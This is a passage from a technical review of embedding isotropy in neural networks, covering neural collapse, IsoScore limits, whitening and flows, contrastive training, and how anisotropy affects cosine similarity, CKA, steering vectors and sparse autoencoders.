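The number of classes does limit isotropy if the classes are tight. Suppose $C$ classes have each collapsed to a point. Their deviations from the overall mean, weighted by class size, sum to zero, so any one deviation follows from the others. The cloud therefore spans at most $C-1$ directions. Its participation ratio can't exceed $C-1$, which gives

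$$\text{IsoScore} \le \frac{C-2}{d-1} \qquad (2 \le C \le d+1).$$

In 768 dimensions, the limit is 0 for two classes, $8/767$ (about 0.01) for ten, and 0.13 for a hundred. It disappears at 769 classes. The limit does not constrain the triangle because three points can span a plane.

This limit is enough to explain the sentiment experiment, where two collapsed classes would lie on a line and have an IsoScore of 0. The eight tasks in the repeat have two or three classes each, so their IsoScores in several hundred dimensions also had to approach 0 as the classes tightened.

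The limit applies to collapsed classes, and classes can be easy to separate long before they collapse. The table shows ten equally common classes in 768 dimensions, with means all the same distance apart and the same variance within each class in every direction. The first column gives the total variance within classes as a multiple of the total variance between the class means. The last column gives half the distance between two class means, in within-class standard deviations.

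| Variance within classes | IsoScore | Silhouette | Half the distance between means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.044 | 0.31 | 20.7 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 6.5 |

In the last row, the clusters have almost vanished according to the silhouette score, and the spectrum is fairly flat. Yet the boundary between any two classes is 6.5 standard deviations from both means, so the best linear classifier would make practically no mistakes. The variance within classes is spread over 768 directions, but only nine of them matter for telling the classes apart. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) similarly argues that learning new classes from a few examples requires small within-class variance only along the directions relevant to the decision.

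Isotropy therefore conflicts with tight clusters when classes are few, but not with accurate linear classification.

### Neural collapse

Trained image classifiers can come close to full collapse. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network already classifies almost every training image correctly. They trained 480 networks, covering three architectures and seven image datasets with equally large classes, and found four tendencies in the last layer:

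- The variance within each class shrinks towards zero.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ between any two.
- Each class's weight vector in the classifier lines up with that class's mean.
- The classifier ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest.

The means then form a simplex, in which all points are equally far apart. For three classes the cosine is $-\tfrac12$, which gives the equilateral triangle of the counterexample. In general, if the means have length 1, their covariance matrix has $C-1$ eigenvalues equal to $1/(C-1)$, and the rest are zero. Neural collapse therefore makes the spectrum flat across the $C-1$ directions that separate the classes and removes all variance from the others, which gives the highest IsoScore possible for that number of classes.

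In practice, collapse is often incomplete. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that the ratio of within-class to between-class variance in Papyan and colleagues' networks is about 0.0001 for handwritten digits but above 1 for a subset of ImageNet. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) finds no strong evidence of collapse within the usual number of training steps in a ResNet-50 trained on two image datasets or in BERT trained on two text datasets.

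Language models that predict the next token have far more vocabulary entries than hidden dimensions, so the tokens can't form a simplex and the limit on IsoScore doesn't apply. Neural collapse therefore can't explain the steep spectra of models like GPT-2.

### Isotropy and text clustering

Clustering algorithms, like nearest-neighbour readouts, have no weights to compensate for representations that vary more in some directions than in others, so anisotropy should affect them more than linear classifiers. Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) tested this in *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?* on five document collections, each with 3 to 14 known topics.

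Ait-Saada and Nadif took document vectors from BERT and RoBERTa, using either the last layer or the average of all layers. They either left the vectors unchanged or reduced them to ten dimensions by keeping the top principal directions, by keeping and whitening those directions, or by using UMAP, a nonlinear method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. This gave 80 cases. In each, they ran k-means and a cosine-based version of it, then compared the resulting groups with the true topics.

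Across the 80 cases, the correlations between isotropy and clustering quality ranged from −0.15 to 0.07, and none was significant. Whitening gave the most isotropic vectors and better clusters than the raw vectors. UMAP gave better clusters still, although it usually lowered isotropy. Even the cosine version of k-means clustered almost as well when isotropy fell.

The study doesn't test the incompatibility argument directly, because its isotropy scores are average cosine and two versions of the partition score, all of which depend on the mean. It also pools five collections of different difficulty, which could hide a relationship between isotropy and clustering quality within each one. Mickus and colleagues cite the study as showing that high anisotropy produces good clusters, but its results support only the claim that isotropy did not predict clustering quality.

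### Fine-tuning with an IsoScore\* penalty

Rudman and Eickhoff changed isotropy on purpose, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. While fine-tuning BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT, they minimised

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \gamma\,(1-\text{IsoScore}^\star),$$

where IsoScore\* comes from the token vectors of all layers pooled together. A positive $\gamma$ pushes the cloud towards isotropy and a negative $\gamma$ pushes it away. They used nine language tasks and averaged each result over five random seeds.

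The average was higher with the best negative $\gamma$ than with ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, equal in one and lower in five. The table shows some of the larger gains and two of the exceptions, with standard deviations across seeds.

| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | With reduced isotropy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, finding answers in a passage (SQuAD, exact match) | 78.82 ± 0.25 | 80.02 ± 0.10 |
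| ALBERT, judging whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI) | 90.28 ± 0.42 | 91.41 ± 0.43 |
| ALBERT, entailment (RTE) | 71.34 ± 0.81 | 72.56 ± 1.29 |
| DistilBERT, grading film reviews (SST-5) | 49.48 ± 0.28 | 50.13 ± 0.23 |
| ALBERT, sentence similarity (STS-B) | 89.07 ± 0.20 | 88.91 ± 0.23 |
| DistilBERT, QNLI | 87.40 ± 0.34 | 86.25 ± 0.32 |

BERT's gain on SQuAD is about ten times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. ALBERT's gain on RTE is less than twice its standard error. DistilBERT's loss on QNLI is more than five times its standard error, so it is as statistically reliable as most of the gains.

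Rudman and Eickhoff searched 27 combinations of batch size, learning rate and training length for every method, but for their own they also searched six values of $\gamma$ and four amounts of shrinkage, or 24 further settings. The cosine penalty they compared it with had a fixed strength. Trying more settings produces apparent gains even if their method does nothing. If the five-seed averages had a standard error of 0.18 points, which is typical of these tasks, the best of 24 independent settings would beat the true average by about 0.35 points. The median gain over the 27 combinations was 0.29. The paper doesn't make clear whether the reported runs are separate from those used for tuning, so selection could account for many of the small gains, though not for BERT's gain on SQuAD.

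The best value of $\gamma$ was negative in all 27 cases, although half of the values tried were positive, so selection can't explain the sign. This is strong evidence that pushing these models towards isotropy during fine-tuning is worse than pushing them away from it, but weaker evidence that pushing them away is better than doing neither. In 19 of the 27 cases the best value was −1, the mildest negative setting in the search.

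The positive penalty also didn't produce isotropic inputs for the classifier. It raised IsoScore\* mainly in the early layers, while the later layers stayed highly anisotropic. The experiment therefore shows the harm from pushing a model towards isotropy more than it shows how well an isotropic last layer performs. Rudman and Eickhoff note that fine-tuning forces rapid changes on a model that is already anisotropic, and that training with the penalty from the start might give different results.

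They explain their results partly by the incompatibility argument, but class clusters can't be the whole explanation, because the link between low isotropy and good performance was among the clearest on STS-B, where the model predicts similarity ratings rather than classes. The limit on the number of directions is a broader explanation. A readout with one output needs variance along only one direction, and a penalty that spreads variance over hundreds of others may interfere with learning it.

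### The cost of collapse for new classes

Collapse works well for separating the classes a network was trained on, but it removes the differences within them. If every photograph of a car had the same vector, no readout could distinguish between makes. A ridge probe can easily miss differences that survive with very little variance.

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) compared nine training losses for image classification. They trained eight ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with each loss and fitted linear probes to the frozen features on eight other datasets. They measured class separation as one minus the ratio of the average cosine distance within classes to the average cosine distance over all pairs. The table gives accuracies in percent for four of the losses.

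| Loss | Class separation | ImageNet | Food-101 | Stanford Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 0.349 | 77.0 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 77.6 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 77.9 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 77.2 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

Across all nine losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93. The effect was weakest on Pets, where 25 of the 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. When Kornblith and colleagues fitted new classifiers for the ImageNet classes, using 40,000 images the networks hadn't trained on, the features with more class separation did better. They describe such features as overfitted to the training classes rather than to the training images.

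Loss functions differ in more than the class separation they produce, so the most convincing evidence comes from varying one setting of a single loss. Cosine softmax has a temperature, which divides the similarity scores before the softmax. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but increased class separation from 0.634 to 0.770 and lowered accuracy on Stanford Cars from 38.6% to 25.7%.

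The disadvantage mostly disappears after fine-tuning the whole network. On Stanford Cars, networks trained with the nine losses then all reached between 91.2% and 91.8% accuracy. The losses had produced similar representations in most of the network and different ones only in the last few layers, which fine-tuning changes substantially.

These results concern collapse, which differs from a steep spectrum. A fully collapsed ResNet-50, with 2,048 output dimensions and 1,000 ImageNet classes, would have an IsoScore of 0.49. Its spectrum would be far flatter than those of the transformers Rudman and colleagues measured, but its features could not distinguish between images in the same class.

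More recent evidence is mixed. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes, using a penalty on close neighbours to discourage collapse in the main part and fixed simplex weights to encourage it in a later part. They then probed both parts on eight other datasets. In a VGG17 network, the average error was 41.9% for the less collapsed part and 66.4% for the more collapsed one. The more collapsed part was better for detecting images from outside the training classes, wrongly accepting 65% of them compared with 88% for the less collapsed part.

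Comparing two parts of one network mixes the effect of collapse with that of depth. Compared with ordinary networks, the method lowered transfer error from 49.5% to 41.9% for VGG17, but only from 49.4% to 47.7% for ResNet18 and from 52.7% to 52.6% for a small vision transformer. The VGG17 gain depended on a change in normalisation. With standard batch normalisation, the method's error was 52.0%, slightly worse than the ordinary network's, even though its features were less collapsed.

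*Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite of Kornblith and colleagues' trend. The researchers designed losses that bring networks closer to neural collapse and tested the frozen features on eight datasets. The average score was 67.0 with cross-entropy, 68.7 with NormFace (a close relative of cosine softmax) and 70.7 with their best loss. However, a method that fixes the classifier's weights to a simplex from the start scored only 54.6, so moving towards collapse doesn't reliably help either.

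The temperature may explain part of the disagreement. In Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, cosine softmax at its lowest temperature, 0.01, reached 62.9% on Stanford Cars, compared with 60.3% for ordinary cross-entropy. The baselines also differ greatly. Koromilas and colleagues' features reached only 25.9% on the car photographs with cross-entropy and 38.1% with their best loss. A weaker network or a less carefully tuned probe could change the order of the losses. Koromilas and colleagues also mention earlier arguments that collapsed features may fail to separate fine sub-classes, but their transfer tests weren't designed to examine this.

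Whether features transfer also depends on how the new classes relate to the training classes. *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses a two-layer network after a single training step. The learned part of its features depends on a new input only through the input's inner products with differences between the training classes' means. With $C$ classes, these differences span at most $C-1$ dimensions, a limit in input space that matches the one on collapsed representations. New inputs that differ only in directions orthogonal to these differences get the same learned features.

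The theory predicts that a new class forms a tighter cluster the more it resembles a training class. Two new classes move apart if they resemble different training classes and closer together if they resemble the same one. The theory covers only one training step, but Yoo and colleagues' experiments with realistic image datasets agree with its main prediction. Adding training classes related to the new ones made the new classes cluster better, while adding unrelated classes did not.

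## Cosine similarity, whitening and interpretability tools

A linear probe can learn weights that compensate for anisotropy. Cosine similarity, which search engines can use to rank documents, has no such weights, and neither do many of the tools researchers use to study a model's internals. A few dominant directions or a large mean vector can therefore change the results.

### How one direction dominates cosine similarity

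The inner product of two centred vectors is a sum with one term per principal direction. For two independent draws from the cloud, the term for direction $i$ has mean zero and variance $\lambda_i^2$. Direction $i$ therefore accounts for a share

$$\frac{\lambda_i^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

of the differences between inner products. Because the eigenvalues are squared, a direction with half of the variance in 768 dimensions, with the rest spread evenly, accounts for 99.9% of these differences.

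Suppose sentence vectors have mean (0, 0, 20) and three uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations 5, 1 and 1. The first coordinate depends on punctuation and the other two on topic. Sentences A = (5, 1, 21) and B = (−5, 1, 21) share a topic, while A and C = (5, −1, 19) share only their punctuation.

| Treatment | Cosine of A and B (same topic) | Cosine of A and C (same punctuation) |
|---|---|---|
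| None | 0.893 | 0.995 |
| Subtract the mean | −0.852 | 0.852 |
| Subtract the mean and whiten | 0.333 | −0.333 |
| Subtract the mean and remove the top direction | 1 | −1 |

The long mean vector makes both raw cosines high. Centring removes that effect, but C still looks more similar to A than B does, because the punctuation coordinate dominates the inner product. Whitening divides that coordinate by 5, so the two topic coordinates together outweigh it. Removing the punctuation coordinate works even better here, but only because it contains no information about topic. If the first coordinate depended on topic and the others on punctuation, whitening and removal would both make the results worse.

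### Removing the top directions

The method of Mu and Viswanath, called all-but-the-top, has three steps:

1. Subtract the mean $\mu$ from every vector.
2. Find the principal directions $u_1, \dots, u_d$.
3. Subtract each vector's components along the first $k$ of them, which gives
$$x' = x-\mu-\sum_{i=1}^k \big(u_i^\top(x-\mu)\big)\,u_i .$$

*Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018) explains that removing the top directions of word vectors should bring cosines closer to human similarity ratings, because those directions largely encode word frequency, which arguably has little to do with meaning. *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) applies the same steps to transformer representations and lets the user choose $k$.

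This method sets $k$ eigenvalues to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so it doesn't make the spectrum flat. It also discards whatever the removed directions encode.

### Whitening and flows

Whitening keeps every direction but gives each the same variance. *WhiteningBERT* (2021) applies it to sentence vectors from BERT-type models. The inner product of two whitened vectors is

$$(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu),$$

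so each direction's contribution is divided by its eigenvalue.

In practice, users often keep only the first few whitened coordinates. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026), which uses whitening to choose training examples, notes that this saves storage, speeds up search and often improves retrieval. Dropping the rest also avoids amplifying noise in the weakest directions. Truncated whitening scales down the directions that all-but-the-top removes, but it keeps them.

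A normalising flow is a more flexible alternative. It is an invertible neural network $g$, trained to map sentence vectors $u$ to a standard Gaussian distribution. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) introduced this method for BERT under the name BERT-flow. Training maximises the average of

$$\log \mathcal N\big(g(u);\,0, I\big) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial g}{\partial u}\right| .$$

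The first term is largest when all vectors map to the origin. The second term prevents this by penalising maps that shrink the space. BERT's own weights don't change. If $g$ can only shift and linearly transform the vectors, the best solution is whitening, up to a rotation. A flow can also change features that the covariance doesn't capture, such as curvature and clusters.

The 2020 paper reports significant gains over the best earlier sentence vectors on various similarity tasks, and *TSDAE* (2021) reproduced its results with a separate implementation. However, the review *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) cites a test in which BERT-flow did worse than a plain average of BERT's vectors when Euclidean distance replaced cosine, so the gain may be specific to cosine. *Isotropic Representation Can Improve Dense Retrieval* (2022) applies flows and whitening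 to document search.

### Contrastive training

Contrastive training changes the model itself. It gives matching texts similar vectors and pushes other pairs apart. For a text $x$ with match $x^+$, a common loss is

$$L = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(x,x^+)/\tau\big)}{\sum_y \exp\big(\cos(x,y)/\tau\big)},$$

where $y$ runs over the match and the other texts in the batch, and $\tau$ is a temperature.

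The denominator explains why this loss tends to flatten the spectrum. Scale all vectors to length 1 and expand the logarithm of the average exponential to second order. If the mean is zero, the average over texts is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2\tau^2\,\text{PR}},$$

where PR is the participation ratio. A non-zero mean adds a term close to $\lVert\mu\rVert^2/\tau$. The loss therefore favours a short mean and a high participation ratio. This approximation is rough at low temperatures, and the numerator has a different effect, since it removes variance that doesn't help to identify the match. *Whitening-based Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings* (2023) adds whitening to contrastive training to spread the vectors more evenly.

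In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita et al. (2025) tracked a T5 language model through contrastive training. Its search performance improved and its IsoScore rose, but the score stayed around 0.07 to 0.08. Search can therefore improve while the spectrum remains far from flat. The training also teaches the model which sentences match, so the improvement can't be attributed to isotropy alone.

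### No consistent gain after fine-tuning

*On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* tested whether similar corrections help when the model is fine-tuned for a task. It compared a cosine penalty, two penalties that slow the decay of the output matrix's singular values, and a flow. Each experiment had three runs.

The results table has 100 comparisons between corrected and ordinary versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on nine language-understanding tasks. Only two of these comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement from correction, which is about as many as chance alone would produce at the 5% level used.

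Results were no better for translation and summarisation. The first two rows of the table show BLEU, a translation score, and the last shows ROUGE-1, which measures overlap with a reference summary.

| Task | No correction | Cosine penalty | Singular-value penalty (polynomial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Romanian | 26.15 | 26.07 | 22.94 |
| German to English | 22.81 | 23.03 | 16.27 |
| News summaries | 38.21 | 38.21 | 37.36 |

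The singular-value penalties made the output vectors almost perfectly isotropic. On some language-understanding tasks, they left models predicting the same class for every input, so the penalties may have disrupted training in ways unrelated to isotropy. Models using the flow scored similarly to uncorrected models, but in translation the flow required 10.5 times as much computation per pass through the data.

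These results are compatible with BERT-flow's gains. On the sentence-similarity task STS-B, the flow changed fine-tuned BERT's correlation with human ratings from 80.9 to 78.9, well within the variation between runs. A fine-tuned model predicts the rating with a learned output layer, which can compensate for anisotropy. BERT-flow was designed for cosine similarity between frozen vectors, which has no learned parameters to make that correction.

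*Shrink the longest* (Kudrjashov, Karpik and Klyshinsky, 2025) reports slight gains from a different penalty, which evens out the distances between neighbouring vectors within each class. In RoBERTa fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases, the penalty lowered the top direction's share of the centred variance from 83% to 61%, but raised the task score only from 0.908 to 0.911. The clearest gain in the paper's four tests was for BERT on judging grammatical acceptability, where the score rose from 0.575 to 0.588. That model was still very anisotropic after the correction, with one direction holding 47% of the variance.

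### When cosine is enough

In Parupudi's comparison of similarity measures, cosine did worse than the alternatives only on the nine encoders with more than 1% of their variance in a single coordinate, so measuring that share is a practical way to check whether cosine is suitable. On those nine, comparing the rank order of two vectors' coordinates raised the correlation with the correct labels by 0.053 on average. Measures based on absolute differences, such as Manhattan distance, raised it by 0.028 to 0.051. GPT-2 was the extreme case, with 41% of its variance in one coordinate and an average cosine of 0.996, and the best alternative raised its correlation by 0.148.

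How a model was trained is a less reliable guide to whether cosine similarity will work well than how isotropic its embeddings are. E5-Mistral's embeddings are anisotropic despite its contrastive training, and other similarity measures outperform cosine on them. Cosine works as well as any other measure on multilingual BERT, which was not trained contrastively but has well-spread embeddings.

To test whether the dominant directions cause the problem, Parupudi removed them. On the nine anisotropic encoders, cosine's average correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.364 with one direction removed and to 0.417 with ten removed. The best alternative's advantage over cosine fell by 87%. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10%, so the effect is specific to the top directions.

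These figures also suggest that removing ten directions and keeping cosine works better than changing the similarity measure, which would raise the average correlation to about 0.38 at best. Neither change brings these encoders close to the well-spread ones, which averaged 0.602 with cosine. Removing ten directions from the well-spread encoders lowered their correlation by 0.014, because their top directions contained useful information.

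Rank-based measures also depend on more than the spectrum. They work because a coordinate with a very large value still counts as only one rank. Rotating the cloud to spread the dominant direction across all the coordinates would leave every eigenvalue and cosine unchanged, but would probably remove most of the advantage of comparing ranks.

### Dropping dimensions from text embeddings

Takeshita and colleagues removed a random half of the coordinates from the embeddings of six contrastively trained encoders and tested them on 14 search and 12 classification datasets. The encoders kept about 90% of their original performance in search and 95% in classification. One might expect a larger loss if they used every dimension well.

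Takeshita and colleagues found that neither anisotropy nor outlier dimensions explain this robustness. Contrastive training made T5's vectors more isotropic but hardly changed the share of performance that survived truncation. In five of the six encoders, removing outlier dimensions had about the same effect as removing other dimensions. The exception was E5-Mistral, where removing 32 outlier dimensions gave a search score of 0.651 and removing 32 others gave 0.626. Parupudi found that cosine similarity worked poorly for this encoder.

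Even a perfectly isotropic cloud would tolerate much of this truncation. If the coordinates are independent and have equal variance, the cosine computed from a random $m$ of $d$ coordinates differs from the full cosine of two unrelated vectors by about

$$\sqrt{\frac1m\Big(1-\frac md\Big)} .$$

Keeping 384 of 768 coordinates gives a typical error of 0.036 in cosine similarity. Pairs whose similarities differ by much more than that stay in the same order, so robustness to dropping dimensions isn't evidence that the dimensions were unused.

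Takeshita and colleagues suggest another explanation, that many coordinates make performance worse. They removed E5-large's 1,024 coordinates one at a time, and for 430 of them the classification score rose. Most of these changes were only a few ten-thousandths of a point on a scale from 0 to 1. If coordinates had no real effect, about half would still appear harmful by chance. But many of the same coordinates appeared harmful across tasks, so chance probably isn't the whole explanation.

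Some encoders produce different vectors for the same text depending on a prompt that describes the task. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) ran 10,000 Wikipedia texts through such encoders. The table shows IsoScores for three of these encoders.

| Prompt | gte-Qwen2 | SFR-2 | Nomic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.156 |
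| Clustering | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.136 |
| Search query | 0.078 | 0.112 | 0.211 |
| Search passage | 0.081 | 0.056 | 0.193 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.078 | 0.053 | 0.213 |

gte-Qwen2's 3,584-dimensional embeddings have a participation ratio of about 20 with classification prompts and about 280 with query prompts. Classification also requires far fewer coordinates than search. Using only the first two coordinates, gte-Qwen2 scored 76.3 on classification, compared with 75.7 for E5-large using all 1,024. Cutting gte-Qwen2's embeddings to 512 coordinates lowered its search score by about 1.5 points.

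The number of distinctions each task requires probably explains the pattern. Four of the five classification tasks have only two classes, while a search engine has to distinguish every document from all the others. But a higher IsoScore doesn't mean a better encoder. Tsukagoshi and Sasano found that larger models had lower scores than smaller ones but performed better, even after truncation to the same number of dimensions.

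### Comparing languages inside a model

Interpretability researchers use geometric scores to measure whether a model represents different languages in the same way. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* applied four such scores to 21 models, then fine-tuned each model on English examples and tested it on other languages. The table shows each score's rank correlation with performance on those languages.

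| Score | What it compares | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | Overall arrangement of translated sentences in two languages | 0.14 |
| Neuron correlation | Each coordinate's values on translated sentences | 0.84 |
| Gaussian mixture score | How many tokens fit another language's Gaussian better than their own | 0.52 |
| Local overlap | How often a token's nearest neighbours come from other languages | 0.90 |

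The average cosine between random hidden states was between 0.86 and 0.99 at the layers where the models shared the most between languages. Subtracting the mean vector changed the local overlap score by only 0.003 on average, so the mean vector's large norm wasn't the main problem for local overlap.

The spectrum caused the most serious failure. The Gaussian mixture score first keeps the principal directions that together account for 98% of the variance. In every model with a high score, this left only two directions, and probes could no longer identify the language from them. The score also failed to detect real sharing between languages, giving 0.03 for both XGLM-4.5B and OPT-6.7B although XGLM transferred much better to other languages (0.55 against 0.41).

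The study attributes CKA's poor performance to the direction that all the vectors share. Standard CKA subtracts the mean, so dominant principal directions are a more likely cause. CKA weights each pair of directions by the product of their eigenvalues. If the representations of two languages both have eigenvalues 25, 1 and 1 but share only the first principal direction, their CKA is 625/627, or about 0.997.

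Anisotropy interfered with these measurements without preventing transfer. Qwen3 and SmolLM3, the families that transferred best, were also the most anisotropic.

### Steering vectors

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its hidden states as it runs. One way to find the vector is to average the hidden states over texts that show the desired behaviour. This average also contains the mean of all hidden states, which is unrelated to the behaviour.

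Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, showed how much the mean can obscure differences between hidden states. They averaged GPT-2 XL's hidden states over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, then looked up the tokens that best matched each average. All three lists began with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After they subtracted the average over general training text, the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and "mystical".

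They also used vectors to make GPT-J perform simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. At layer 15, centring raised average accuracy on six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%, mostly because of large gains on capitals and on English–French translation. Centring didn't help at every layer, and differences in anisotropy between layers didn't seem to predict where it would help.

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a widely used alternative, the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation over texts without the behaviour from the average over texts with it. Centring does not change the resulting vector because the shared mean cancels, as *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) points out.

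The spectrum still affects how accurately one can estimate this vector. With $n$ independent texts in each set, the standard error along direction $i$ is $\sqrt{2\lambda_i/n}$. For eigenvalues 25, 1 and 1 and 100 texts per set, the standard error is 0.71 along the first direction and 0.14 along each of the others. A steering vector estimated from a small sample can therefore have a sizeable random component along the dominant direction.

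### Dead features in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder approximates each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few active features, each a direction chosen from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. A feature that never activates is called "dead" and wastes space in the dictionary.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace many dead features to a long mean. Before training, feature $i$ responds to an input $x$ with

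$$w_i^\top x = w_i^\top\mu + w_i^\top(x-\mu).$$

The first term is the same for every input. If it is very negative, no input can activate the feature. Let $\gamma$ be the length of the mean divided by the square root of the total variance. For Gaussian data and 100,000 inputs, the expected fraction of features that can never respond positively is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. This gives practically none at $\gamma=1$, 8% at $\gamma=3$ and 30% at $\gamma=8$. In autoencoders that keep only the $k$ strongest responses, many more die because they never rank among those $k$.

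For vectors of similar length, average cosine equals $\gamma^2/(1+\gamma^2)$, which is 0.9 at $\gamma=3$ and 0.98 at $\gamma=8$. Average cosine is therefore a suitable warning sign here.

In the protein model ESM3, subtracting the mean reduced the share of features that were dead before training from 83% to nearly zero. With centring, an autoencoder with 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, compared with 73 for an autoencoder with 8,192 features and no centring. Centring made little difference for GPT-2 and Pythia because their $\gamma$ was already low.

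Evo1 is a model of DNA in which four of 4,096 principal directions hold 99% of the variance. Centring still left 73% of the features dead before training, but whitening reduced this to zero. Simon and colleagues therefore recommend centring for most models and whitening only where the effective rank is below about 2% of the dimension.

### How a dominant direction distorts autoencoder scores

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder by the share of variance it reproduces. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that this can hide large errors. If the top direction holds a share $p_1$ of the variance and the autoencoder reproduces it perfectly, then

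$$\text{unexplained share of all variance} = (1-p_1)\times\text{unexplained share outside the top direction}.$$

In Qwen2.5-7B, $p_1$ is about 99.9%. The autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the top direction.

The dominant direction also makes the features that look most important vary more between training runs. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the language model's loss rose without them. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in a second training run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. Many different combinations of features can rebuild the dominant direction equally well, so each run learns a different one.

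They solved this by removing the top direction before training and adding it back to the output. In affected models, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Errors outside the top direction fell in every model tested, by 0.8% to 33.9%. But a steep spectrum isn't the only cause. On GPT-2, penalising large feature activations raised the recurring share from 6.4% to 94.9% without changing the hidden states.

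Leaving out the first token of each text lowered the top direction's share in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B from 97% to 3%, which confirms for this model that the first token produces most of the middle-layer anisotropy. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share stayed at 99.7%, so the first token can't be the only source there.

Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, whitened hidden states from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B before training sparse autoencoders on them. The accuracy of single-feature probes rose from about 0.76 to 0.81, while the variance explained fell by about 5%. Scores on two tests of whether features separate concepts cleanly improved for autoencoders with a penalty on activations, but not for those that keep a fixed number of features active.

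Whitening lowers explained variance, but this is a weak objection to it because that score depends so heavily on the top directions. Delisle and Tan found that whitening on Qwen2.5-7B reduced the error outside the top direction by 39.4%, compared with 37.6% for removing that direction, but made the total error 2.4 times as large. The total error may still need to be low if the reconstruction will be put back into the language model.

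Vector length can also affect features, separately from the mean and the spectrum. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, replaced the encoder's inner product with a learned mixture of cosine and length. At the same reconstruction quality, the resulting features matched recognisable concepts far more often, though not on every task or at every depth.

### Which tools depend on the spectrum

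The table shows how two changes to a cloud affect common tools. The first adds the same vector to every point, and the second stretches the cloud along its principal directions.

| Tool | Adding a constant vector | Stretching the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Changes the result | Changes the result |
| Nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance | No effect | Changes the result |
| CKA | No effect | Changes the result |
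| Neuron correlation | No effect | No effect if the principal directions are the coordinate axes |
| Difference-in-means steering | No effect | Changes the sampling error along each direction |
| Sparse autoencoder | Can create dead features | Can create dead features and distort scores |
| Linear probe without a penalty, unique solution | No effect | No effect |
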